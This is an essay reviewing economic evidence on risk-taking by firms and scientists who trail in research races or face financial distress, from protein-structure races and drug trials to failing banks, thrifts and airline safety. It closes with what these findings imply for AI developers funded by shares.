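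## Patent races and races to publish

Firms and scientists in a research race often hide their progress, so many learn that they were behind only when a rival announces the result. Mutual fund managers, by contrast, know when they are behind because funds publish their returns. The secrecy in research races makes them hard to study, and few researchers have directly compared leaders with trailing competitors.

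A team that fears a rival is ahead can spend more, choose a more unusual project, or finish sooner by working less carefully. Studies often merge these responses, but they have different implications for the claim about AI developers. Spending more adds effort but need not make the results more variable. Choosing an unusual project is a gamble in the strict sense, because it could put the team ahead or leave it with nothing. Working less carefully resembles cutting back on safety, but it may not be much of a gamble, since a team often knows roughly how much time it will save and how much quality it will lose.

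### Disk-drive makers

Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that disk-drive makers trailing the industry leader innovated more. The effect was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when many new firms were entering the market. Firms have less reason to watch a particular rival in either situation, which suggests that trailing firms were responding to the leader.

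This is the opposite of what happens in race models where the follower does less research or drops out. Lerner links it to the economist Jennifer Reinganum's work, in which an established firm gains less from a new product because it would replace one the firm already sells. Suppose a new drive would earn $100 million. A leader whose current drive earns $60 million gains $40 million by replacing it, while a trailing firm whose drive earns $20 million gains $80 million. The trailing firm therefore has the stronger reason to innovate, even if neither firm likes risk.

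Igami, an economist at Yale, used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how much this matters. Established firms had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move first, yet they adopted new technology later than entrants did. Their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51% of the delay. Established firms aren't always the technological leaders, but the estimate suggests that Lerner's result may have as much to do with leaders' caution as with followers' willingness to take risks.

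*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on the same industry from 1977 to 1997 and reports that leaders kept their position in mature generations of drives. Small firms brought their own products to market when they pioneered a new generation, but when they improved an older one, they licensed out the improvement.

*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which challengers had more incentive to innovate than firms defending a position. So the evidence that trailing firms try to catch up is fairly good. But a count of innovations doesn't show whether a firm spent more, took a more unusual approach or sold a less reliable product.

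### Drug companies

If drug companies were racing for a single prize, each should respond when a rival invests more. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) found little sign of this in internal data on individual research programmes at ten major companies. The companies' investments were only weakly related once the analysis allowed for scientific advances that attracted all of them at the same time. Without that adjustment, companies that all spent more on a disease after a breakthrough in understanding it could appear to be racing.

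When a competitor's drug fails, other companies have a reason to continue, because more of the market is left for them, and a reason to stop, because the failure may show that a shared approach doesn't work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, compared how often companies ended projects with and without such news and found that the second reason dominated. Companies more than doubled their rate of ending projects when the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology. If they had only been racing to be first, they would have ended fewer projects after a rival's failure, since each remaining company had moved closer to first place.

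Some companies also abandon drug projects because of competition. *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* estimates that these withdrawals account for 8.4% of all abandoned drug projects, and up to 35% for some diseases. In the study's simulations, new drugs would reach consumers 23% faster if no company withdrew for this reason. These figures depend on a model of how companies make decisions, but they suggest that the discouragement effect exists outside the laboratory.

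There is less evidence on whether companies choose more unusual projects when they are behind. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates inspire more successful later drugs than incremental ones do, but are harder to evaluate. A company that needs to catch up may therefore be reluctant to develop novel drugs, also because some of the benefit may go to its rivals.

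Companies' finances also seem to affect how much risk they take. According to Conter and Ion (2025), Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou found that companies invested more in novel drugs after Medicare Part D, the American programme that pays for older people's prescriptions, eased their financial constraints. None of these drug studies compares the novelty of projects at leading and trailing companies, so they don't test the theoretical prediction that trailing companies gamble more.

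### Measuring haste in protein research

The best evidence on quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a protein into crystals, expose the crystals to X-rays and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Extra time can produce better crystals and a better-fitting model. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the first model released for each of 20,434 proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

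They counted two teams as racing if both had worked on the same or a very similar protein and the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. The archive keeps deposits secret until publication and releases unpublished ones after a year, so a team that loses after depositing still appears in the data. About 7% of the proteins in the sample were in such a race.

A recorded race is only a rough guide to how much competition a scientist feared. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations a paper on it would probably attract. They based the estimate on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They expected promising proteins to attract more teams, and proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were in a race nearly 10% of the time,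 compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile.

To measure speed, Hill and Stein used the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the time spent growing crystals. They combined three measures of quality into one index:

- the level of detail in the X-ray data, called resolution
- how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, called R-free
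- how many parts of the protein's backbone bend at implausible angles

The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate their scores. Unlike a citation count, the index also doesn't depend on how important the protein is.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential and low-potential proteins | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 lower |
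| The same, within each lead scientist's own projects | No clear difference | 0.5 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the difference among scientists who compete less | 4 months faster | 0.4 lower |
| Human proteins and others | 2 months faster | 0.2 lower |
| Proteins in a recorded race and others | 5 months faster | No clear difference |

Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty does not appear to explain the whole quality gap. Controlling for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10%. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race because they receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of them. These groups had a smaller quality gap, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less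 time on them. The 0.4 in the table is the ordinary laboratories' decline in quality minus that of the structural-genomics groups. It may understate the effect of competition, because the structural-genomics groups probably compete a little too.

The comparison with human proteins relies on their medical uses, which make them 3.3 percentage points more likely than other proteins to be in a race. Human proteins are, if anything, slightly less complex than other proteins.

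The last row of the table fits less well. Proteins in a recorded race took less time to solve, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein expected a weak result because their record of races is so noisy, but this kind of noise should shrink the effects on speed and quality by the same proportion. Compared with the estimates based on human proteins, the effect on speed is about a twelfth as large, while the effect on quality almost vanishes. One possible reason is that proteins two teams solve at about the same time are easier than average, which would hide some of the damage from rushing.

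A survey experiment gives more direct evidence that competition causes the haste. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that the chance of a rival team was below 10% and others that it was above 90%. The first group expected to spend 17 months on the project and the second group 11. The second group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, although their overall score for care was only 3.4% lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most other fields. These are answers about imaginary projects from the minority of scientists who replied, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

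Other people bear much of the cost of rushed work. About 35% of the protein structures from ordinary laboratories lack the detail that drug designers need. Other teams often solve the same structure again and recover most of the lost quality, but they usually have to start from scratch, and the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure.

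A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review research, connects these findings to a worry about patents. Because the patent goes to the first person to file, an inventor may rush to file instead of refining the invention.

*Race to the Bottom* shows the effect of racing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being behind. In its model, two identical scientists hurry by the same amount because neither knows who started first and is therefore ahead. Its field data compare crowded projects with less crowded ones. A leader who fears a close rival would have the same reason to rush as the rival does.

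### Winners and losers

Hill and Stein's other study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), compares winners and losers in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. The losers' structures were almost as good as the winners', though they should have been worse if trailing teams cut more corners than leaders. Resolution averaged 2.33 ångströms for losers and 2.32 for winners, and R-free averaged 0.245 and 0.243 (lower is better for both). Neither difference is statistically significant. The margin of error on resolution still allows a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the comparison rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

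However, most of these teams didn't know they were behind, and the order could change during the race. In one race, scientists at Leiden University collected their X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science*, and Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal. The Leiden team probably didn't know when it was ahead or when it fell behind.

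Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams knew they had lost, and they took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing. They tended to add more structures to their papers and write more about what the protein does, and they more often used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

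Part of the 1.4 years is probably a selection effect, because a slow project is more likely to be unfinished when a rival publishes. The change in the papers is more informative, because it shows that these teams looked for something else to contribute once first place was gone. But they had already lost and had no reason to hurry, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if they had been behind with time left to win.

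### What second place is worth

Losing teams in these races did fairly well, although scientists often describe research as winner-take-all. About 85% of them still published their work. Their papers received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, 21% fewer than the winners' papers.

A reward for second place weakens the motive to gamble. In the earlier 10-point example, the trailing side's gamble was worth about 23 when the winner got 100 and the loser got nothing. If the winner gets 56 and the loser gets 44, the same gamble is worth less than 3.

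The difference is even greater if a gamble can leave the trailing team with nothing to publish. In the winner-take-all version, the team should gamble even with a 70% chance of that outcome. With the 56–44 split, it should refuse if the chance is above about 6%, because it would risk losing a good second prize.

Scientists seem to think races to publish are harsher than they are. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning one, or about 29% of the two papers' combined citations. With a 71–29 split, the trailing side in the example should accept up to about a 23% chance of total failure. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, compared with about 3% estimated from the archive's records. Fear of losing could therefore make scientists rush or gamble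 more than the real rewards justify.

The 44% share can understate the harm of losing, because it comes from races in which both teams had already finished their structures. If a team loses before submitting to a top journal, its paper is rarely accepted there. Losing can also hurt a career, particularly for less experienced scientists, whose other papers over the next five years received 34% fewer citations than those of similar scientists who had won.

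A laboratory's share of citations depends on its reputation as well as on whether it finishes first. Hill and Stein found that a well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory received only 46% when it beat a well-known one. This suggests that a well-known laboratory has less to lose by finishing second than an obscure one does.

A patent seems closer to winner-take-all because it gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention, though usually not to treating a disease. Kettler (1998), in *Competition Through Innovation*, describes how several products can compete within one class of drugs, so a company that finishes second with a different molecule may still have something to sell. Winning can still have lasting benefits. Hill and Stein cite work by Thompson and Kuhn, who identified patent races from applications that examiners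 had rejected because someone else had claimed the invention first. The winners later innovated more than the losers, often in areas related to the original patent.

In the *Race to the Bottom* model, scientists work more slowly and carefully when the rewards for first and second place are closer together. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published slightly earlier. Structural biologists once had a stronger custom. According to Hill and Stein, a team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others to leave that protein alone, which gave it time to finish the work properly. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

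## Firms near bankruptcy

A firm near bankruptcy that takes a long shot, known as gambling for resurrection, mostly risks its lenders' money, whereas a research team that takes one risks its own time and its share of the credit. The firm's motive comes from its debt, so it can have that motive even without a rival.

### Betting with the creditors' money

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100. A safe plan would leave the firm worth 90, and all of that would go to the creditors. A gamble has a 30% chance of leaving the firm worth 150 and a 70% chance of leaving it worth 20.

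| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm | 90 | 150 | 20 | 59 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Creditors receive | 90 | 100 | 20 | 44 |

If the owners gamble, they gain 15 on average and the creditors lose 46, so the firm's total value falls by 31. The creditors would do better to pay the owners not to gamble. A payment of 20, for example, would leave the creditors with 70 instead of 44 and the owners with 20 instead of 15. But creditors can offer this deal only if they learn of the gamble in time, and a large number of bondholders may struggle to agree on one.

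Owners with more to lose would refuse the gamble. If the safe plan left the firm worth 130, they would keep 30 by playing safe and only 15 on average by gambling. They prefer the gamble whenever the safe plan would leave the firm worth less than 115, which includes cases where the firm could still pay its debts in full.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) made this conflict between owners and creditors a central topic in corporate finance. Its argument fits the view of shares as a call option on the firm. If a firm is worth V when its debt D falls due, the owners can either pay the debt and keep the rest or hand the firm to the creditors. The owners therefore receive the larger of V − D and zero, and the creditors receive the smaller of V and D.

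Like any option, the shares are worth more when variance is higher, and the effect is largest when the firm's expected value is close to its debt. Suppose a firm owes 100 and its future value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100. The owners can expect to receive about 4 if the standard deviation is 10 and about 16 if it is 40. If the mean is 200, the same increase in risk adds less than 0.1.

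The owners' payoff resembles a trailing competitor's because, below some point, neither loses more by doing worse. But the owners' motive to gamble depends on the firm's debt, not its rank. A firm can lead its industry and still owe more than it is worth, while the owners of a last-place firm with no debt bear the whole loss from a bad bet. The gamble in the example also combines all three kinds of risk: it is more variable than the safe plan, worse on average and harmful to others.

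Debt can also lead owners to refuse profitable investments. Suppose the firm with the safe plan could spend 5 on a repair that would certainly add 12 to its value. The firm would then be worth 102, but the first 100 would go to lenders. The owners would put in 5 and get back only 2, so they would refuse. Stewart Myers described this problem in 1977. Like the discouragement effect, it can make gambling hard to detect in average results.

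### When uncertainty rises

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, used 40 years of data to test whether distressed firms gamble by investing when the economy is uncertain. A healthy firm usually gains by postponing a large investment at such times, because it can learn more before committing. A distressed firm's owners may gain by investing at once, because volatility raises the chance of a large gain and creditors bear much of the loss. Eisdorfer found that healthy firms invested less when they expected the stock market to be more volatile, while distressed firms invested more.

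This evidence is indirect, since it shows when firms invested but not how risky their projects were. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2013), in *Can investors restrict managerial investment behavior in distressed firms?*, also found that the results for both groups often changed sign or lost statistical significance when they varied the sample, the measures or the control variables.

Eisdorfer's method may have mixed firms whose creditors knew about the trouble with firms whose creditors didn't. To separate the two, a later study used data on 1,610 US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1983 and 2009. It counted a company as truly distressed if it was within ten years of filing, and as visibly distressed if it scored badly on Altman's Z-score, a standard accounting measure of bankruptcy risk. Two years before filing, 49% of the companies still looked healthy on this measure.

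Only the companies that were heading for bankruptcy but looked healthy invested more when uncertainty rose. This result held in every version of the test, and in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. These companies had fewer loan conditions (covenants) limiting their investment, and stock analysts rated them more favourably than the visibly distressed companies.

This evidence is weaker because it relies on hindsight. Suppose a healthy company makes a large investment in a volatile year, loses the money and files for bankruptcy five years later. Pryshchepa and colleagues would count it as a distressed company that had concealed its condition, even though the investment caused the distress. Their result may therefore partly show that risky investment leads to bankruptcy.

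### Oil wells

Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, measured project risk directly. Oil and gas companies must report spending on exploration (looking for new fields) separately from spending on development (drilling where they know there is oil or gas). Among 184 US companies from 1997 to 2010, 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells. On average, the companies put 32% of their investment into exploration.

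Exploration is the sort of bet that might rescue a failing company. Drilling a well takes only a month to a few months. In 13% of the yearly company records, exploration added reserves worth ten times its cost, while in 27% it didn't recover its cost.

Companies put a smaller share of their investment into exploration in the year before they went bankrupt. The difference was about 24% of the average share, but this figure comes from only 16 bankruptcies.

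A company might take on more debt because it already plans to avoid risk, so Gilje also looked at debt problems that companies hadn't chosen. Energy prices collapsed unexpectedly in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, futures prices pointed to oil at $94 a barrel and gas at $9.00 per million British thermal units by December, but oil ended at $41 and gas at $5.94. Two companies with similar debts could end the year in very different financial condition, depending on how much oil and gas each owned.

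The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% among the companies hurt most by the price collapses, and from 4% to 18% in a comparison group that had similar debts beforehand. The harder-hit companies then cut the share of their investment that went to exploration by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group, although the two groups invested similar amounts in total.

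The main objection is that a company with a lot of oil might explore less after an oil crash because its prospects are worse, regardless of its debts. Gilje found no sign that price changes affected companies' mix of drilling in other years, and the two groups behaved alike in tests around 2001 and 2005, when there was no such collapse. The reduction in exploration was also concentrated among companies with short-term debt, a lot of bank debt or strict covenants, which we would not expect if worse prospects were the cause.

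### Hurricanes

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) uses a different source of unexpected trouble, hurricanes. They are hard to predict, and only about half of the firms significantly exposed to them buy insurance. Among the firms in the study that a hurricane struck, the average estimated chance of default within a year rose from 7.5% just before the storm to 14.3% nine months later. Among similar firms elsewhere, it rose only from 6.3% to 8.3%.

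They treated each firm as a portfolio of businesses and estimated the portfolio's risk from the share prices of companies that operated only in those industries. For example, Halliburton, a healthy company, shrank from six lines of business to two in 2007, both in oil and gas services, and its estimated volatility rose from 27.1% to 36.3%.

The study included 178 firms hit by a hurricane. Moderately distressed firms, which ranked between the 60th and 90th percentiles for default risk before the storm, raised their average volatility by 1.2 percentage points, from 28.5%. Healthy firms raised theirs by 0.2 points. Firms in the riskiest tenth lowered theirs by 0.3 points. That fall was not statistically significant, but it was larger and significant in one version that controlled for other differences.

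The increase in risk among moderately distressed firms was larger than at least 90% of the changes in the full sample, though it looks small. These firms increased their risk mainly by closing safer businesses, and they became 12 percentage points more likely to change their main industry.

Aretz and colleagues argue that moderately distressed firms hit by a hurricane took extra risk in ways that harmed creditors. These firms moved money into industries with poorer growth prospects. Over the next ten years, they were six percentage points more likely to fail than highly distressed firms that were also hit. Among firms elsewhere, the moderately distressed were ten points less likely to fail than the highly distressed.

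Theory predicts that the firms closest to failure will gamble most, but creditors probably held them back. Many loan agreements let a lender intervene if the borrower breaks a financial covenant, for example by letting its debts grow too large relative to its income. Highly distressed firms broke covenants far more often than moderately distressed ones. Aretz and colleagues found that, after a hurricane, moderately distressed firms raised their risk if they were complying with their covenants and lowered it if they were violating them.

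Firms that break covenants are probably in worse shape to begin with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of creditor control. The highly distressed group was also small, with only about 18 firms if the struck firms fell into the three groups in the usual proportions. The measure could also miss some gambles, such as a risky new product within an existing business.

Even so, the hurricane study doesn't really contradict Gilje's oil study, because in both, firms close to default didn't gamble. After the price collapses, the harder-hit oil companies had an average default probability of 44%, much closer to the 53% average for highly distressed firms in the hurricane study than to the 6% for moderately distressed ones.

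### Distressed banks

Banks should be especially tempted to gamble because governments insure their deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, so the bank can keep borrowing cheaply while it takes more risk. In the earlier example, the insurer would cover most of the creditors' losses.

In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) tested this on US banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. They called a bank distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures: its capital (the owners' money) as a share of its assets, and the number of standard deviations its profits would have to fall to use up that capital. Such banks had roughly a 20% chance of failing within three years, compared with about 2% for all banks.

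On average, distressed banks became safer over the following year. They raised their capital by about 0.8% of assets in normal times, though by less in the crisis years after 2008. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reported that distressed banks' total assets grew about 8% less than those of other banks. Distressed banks also closed branches, reduced staff, cut dividends and paid lower interest rates on deposits. A bank that wanted to gamble on a large scale would probably have offered higher rates to attract money.

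Some of the improvement may be mean reversion, which was also a problem in the fund studies. Ben-David and colleagues selected banks for their low capital and volatile profits, so both measures would probably have improved somewhat even if the banks had done nothing. Mean reversion can't easily explain the closed branches or the lower deposit rates.

The study excludes banks once they fail, which could hide the worst gamblers. But banks that later failed had also been shrinking and cutting staff. Their capital fell because they lost money and most couldn't or didn't raise more. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that some banks may have gambled, and that banks might have cut risk further if they hadn't been tempted to gamble.

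The table compares how close each group was to failure. The estimates come from different methods, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Group | Estimated chance of default or failure | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately distressed firms (Aretz and colleagues) | 6% within a year, on average | Rose after a hurricane |
| Highly distressed firms (Aretz and colleagues) | 53% within a year, on average | Unchanged or lower |
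| Harder-hit oil and gas firms (Gilje) | 44% after the price collapse | Fell |
| Distressed banks (Ben-David and colleagues) | About 20% within three years | Fell |

Distressed banks were about as close to failure as the industrial firms that gambled, so closeness to failure can't explain the whole difference in risk-taking. The most obvious other difference is that banks have government supervisors.

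### The savings-and-loan crisis

The classic example of gambling for resurrection comes from American savings and loans, or thrifts, which took in deposits and lent the money to home buyers. Most of these loans had fixed interest rates, so when rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits.

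Closing these thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. Regulators let most of them stay open and hoped that interest rates would fall. Much like the thrifts, the fund couldn't cover its existing losses without better luck.

Regulators also made the thrifts look healthier than they were. They cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured accounts to 3%, let thrifts spread some losses over ten years, and let a thrift that took over an insolvent one record the shortfall as an asset. According to the FDIC, someone could start a thrift with $2 million and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets within a year. A fall of less than 0.2% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owner's stake.

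Lawmakers meanwhile allowed thrifts to make riskier loans. Supervision was weak, partly because the thrifts' regulator paid its examiners much less than the banking agencies did and generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984. The thrifts also owned the regional bodies that oversaw them. Interest rates fell, and the industry as a whole made a profit from 1983 to 1986, but the number of insolvent thrifts rose to 705 by 1985.

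| Years | Failures | Assets of failed thrifts | Estimated cost to the insurance fund | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 118 | $43 billion | $3.5 billion | 8% |
| 1983–84 | 77 | $19 billion | $1.3 billion | 7% |
| 1985–87 | 178 | $55 billion | $22 billion | 40% |
| 1988 | 190 | $98 billion | $47 billion | 48% |

These figures, from the FDIC's data, are what one would expect if insolvent thrifts had used the extra time to gamble. But the regulators may also have dealt with the cheapest cases first because they had so little money.

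The final cost was far higher than $25 billion. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut put the cost of failures from 1986 to 1995 at $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Gambling can't account for the whole increase, because $25 billion in 1983 would have grown to about $43 billion by 1990 through 8% interest alone. Curry and Shibut also list regional recessions and the 1986 withdrawal of tax breaks for commercial property among the causes of the crisis.

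The few notorious thrifts that dominate popular accounts probably didn't cause most of the losses. Regulators closed 1,043 thrifts between 1986 and 1995, about a third of the industry, at an average cost of roughly $147 million. Even ten failures costing $3 billion each would account for only a fifth of the total. A larger minority, such as the worst hundred, could still have caused most of the losses.

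We also can't tell from the number of failures how many thrifts gambled. Some failed because of the old mortgages or a local property slump, and others because of fraud. Calavita, Pontell and Tillman treat the crisis as a series of white-collar crimes. Fraud differs from gambling for resurrection because a gambler needs the firm to survive, while an executive who is stealing from it may not care whether it does. Weak supervision and insured deposits made both fraud and gambling easier.

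The crisis is therefore good evidence that insolvent firms can do enormous damage if nobody stops them, but weaker evidence about how the typical insolvent firm behaves. It is also compatible with Ben-David and colleagues' results, because their data come mainly from reports that banks file. Thrifts filed a different form, so the sample probably leaves most of them out.

### What restrains a failing firm

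Lenders with short-term loans can protect themselves by refusing to renew them. In the earlier example, a lender that expected to recover 90 under the safe plan and 44 after a gamble would want its money back as soon as it suspected a gamble. The threat of not renewing is serious because most distressed firms need new money to survive.

Lenders can deter a distressed company from gambling only if they know it is in distress. Pryshchepa and colleagues found that companies that concealed their distress were the ones that appeared to gamble, even though they needed as much outside money as other distressed companies. Their lenders could have stopped them but, with the distress hidden, had no obvious reason to.

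Covenants don't have to mention the gamble itself to help, because they give lenders an early warning and a right to act on it. None of the bank agreements in Gilje's study limited exploration, but companies with stricter financial covenants cut it more. A company close to breaking a covenant has a reason to avoid anything that might make its accounts worse.

Supervisors can also restrain banks when creditors have no reason to, as with insured deposits. A 1991 law required US regulators to step in before a bank's capital ran out. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks reduced their debts more after the law than before it. But the effect was smaller in 2005–2014, when the law was still in force, so it is hard to say how much of the change the law caused.

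Managers may also be more cautious than owners would like. An owner with shares in fifty companies loses little if one company's gamble fails, but that company's chief executive has only one job and one reputation to lose. The law can add to this caution. According to Aretz and colleagues, Becker and Strömberg studied a legal change that made US managers consider creditors' interests when a firm was close to failure. Share volatility fell afterwards at distressed firms, but it also fell at healthy firms, which the change should have affected less.

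Firms that expect to borrow again also have a reputation to protect. Gilje quotes Jensen and Meckling's 1976 remark that a manager with a record of cheating lenders will get worse terms in future. A firm that expects to close next month has much less reason to care about its reputation. None of these studies measured whether distressed firms cut back on safety or had more accidents.

### Companies without lenders

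An AI company that funds itself by selling shares lacks the basic motive to gamble for resurrection. If the firm in the first example had no debt, its owners would receive 90 from the safe plan and 59 on average from the gamble, so they would choose the safe plan. The same applies to an AI laboratory inside a rich parent company, as long as the parent's owners bear the losses. If such a developer gambles because it is behind, the contest is a more likely reason than its debts.

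It also lacks most of the restraints.

| Restraint | Company funded by shareholders | Laboratory inside a rich parent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt | No loans to renew, but it may need new investment regularly | The parent decides whether to renew its budget |
| Covenants | None from lenders, though investors may have seats on the board | None needed, because the parent can give orders |
| Supervisors | No regulator that must step in when its capital runs low | The same |
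| Managers' careers | Founders may have most of their wealth and reputation at stake | Managers may lose their project but find other work in the group |
| Visible distress | Investors may see the accounts, but outsiders often can't | The parent's accounts may hide the laboratory's losses |

Shareholders who provide new money can demand changes, as lenders can, but they may want different ones. A lender never gets back more than it is owed, so it prefers caution. A shareholder gets a share of any success, and one who has invested in many companies may welcome a long shot from each of them, provided it isn't too poor a bet on average. A company that depends on shareholders for money may therefore face as much outside pressure as one that depends on a bank, but less pressure to be cautious.

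Some companies that seem to have no debt have commitments that work like it. Start-up investors often have the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If investors put in 100 on those terms and a sale would bring in only 90, the founders are in the same position as the owners in the first example. Long leases on data centres are another such commitment, because a company has to keep paying even if its plans fail.

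The most important similarity may be that people who never lent the company anything can bear the damage it causes. If a company worth 90 causes 500 of damage, its owners can lose only the 90, and the victims or the public bear the other 410. A rich parent company has more to lose if the courts hold it responsible for the damage. But the public can't restrain either company as a lender could, through loan covenants or by refusing to renew a loan.

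## Safety under financial and competitive pressure

Lenders can stop a distressed firm from gambling, but their pressure can also make its workplaces more dangerous. In Gilje's oil study, lenders' power made companies more cautious about drilling. However, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that employees suffered more injuries and illnesses after creditors intervened over a broken covenant, and it attributes the increase to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. Studies of risky investment therefore can't settle whether firms under pressure cut safety, though studies that count accidents and injuries come closer.

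### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins of 35 large US passenger airlines with their accidents the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose counted accidents that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in each year.

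An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to come only from some airlines having managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

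Rose also studied incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table shows what her estimates imply for an airline whose margin falls by 10 percentage points.

| Size of airline | Accidents the following year | Reported incidents the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32% more | 52% more |
| Medium | 20% more | 31% more |
| Large | 7% more (not statistically significant) | 7% fewer |

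Accidents are so rare that Rose couldn't rule out an equal effect on all three groups. The incident data show a clear difference between the groups, but these data depend on what airlines choose to report. If struggling airlines hid some incidents, the true effect at small and medium airlines would be larger. Rose suggests that the groups may differ because the largest airlines can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives them less freedom to cut back.

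In a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, accidents were instead most likely when an airline's financial performance was close to its target. They became 7% less likely for every 10% that performance differed from the target, in either direction (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*).

One possible explanation is that an airline near its target can reach it by trimming costs, while one far below would still miss it and one far above doesn't need the savings. Similarly, the weightlifters who took the most risk were those with a medal within reach. Madsen's result conflicts with Rose's for the least profitable airlines, where Rose's estimates imply the most accidents and Madsen found relatively few. Rose's method assumes that accidents rise or fall steadily with profit, so it could have missed a peak in the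 middle.

Airlines also seem to reduce other kinds of quality under financial pressure. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, fell when airlines were in financial distress, but that bankruptcy had a different effect. This may be because US bankruptcy law lets an airline keep flying while it suspends many of its debt payments, which relieves some of the pressure to save cash. Mishandled baggage is only a rough indicator of safety, because passengers notice it at once and regulators don't treat it as a danger.

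### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. According to existing estimates, inspections that end in a fine reduce injuries by less than this.

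Injuries didn't predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably wasn't what drove companies to borrow. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself. They therefore turned to three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%
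- the credit squeeze of 2007–08, which hurt companies that had a lot of debt to renew
- swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses

In all three cases, injuries fell when companies gained cash or rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow altered the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the squeeze. But the events affected different companies, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all three results.

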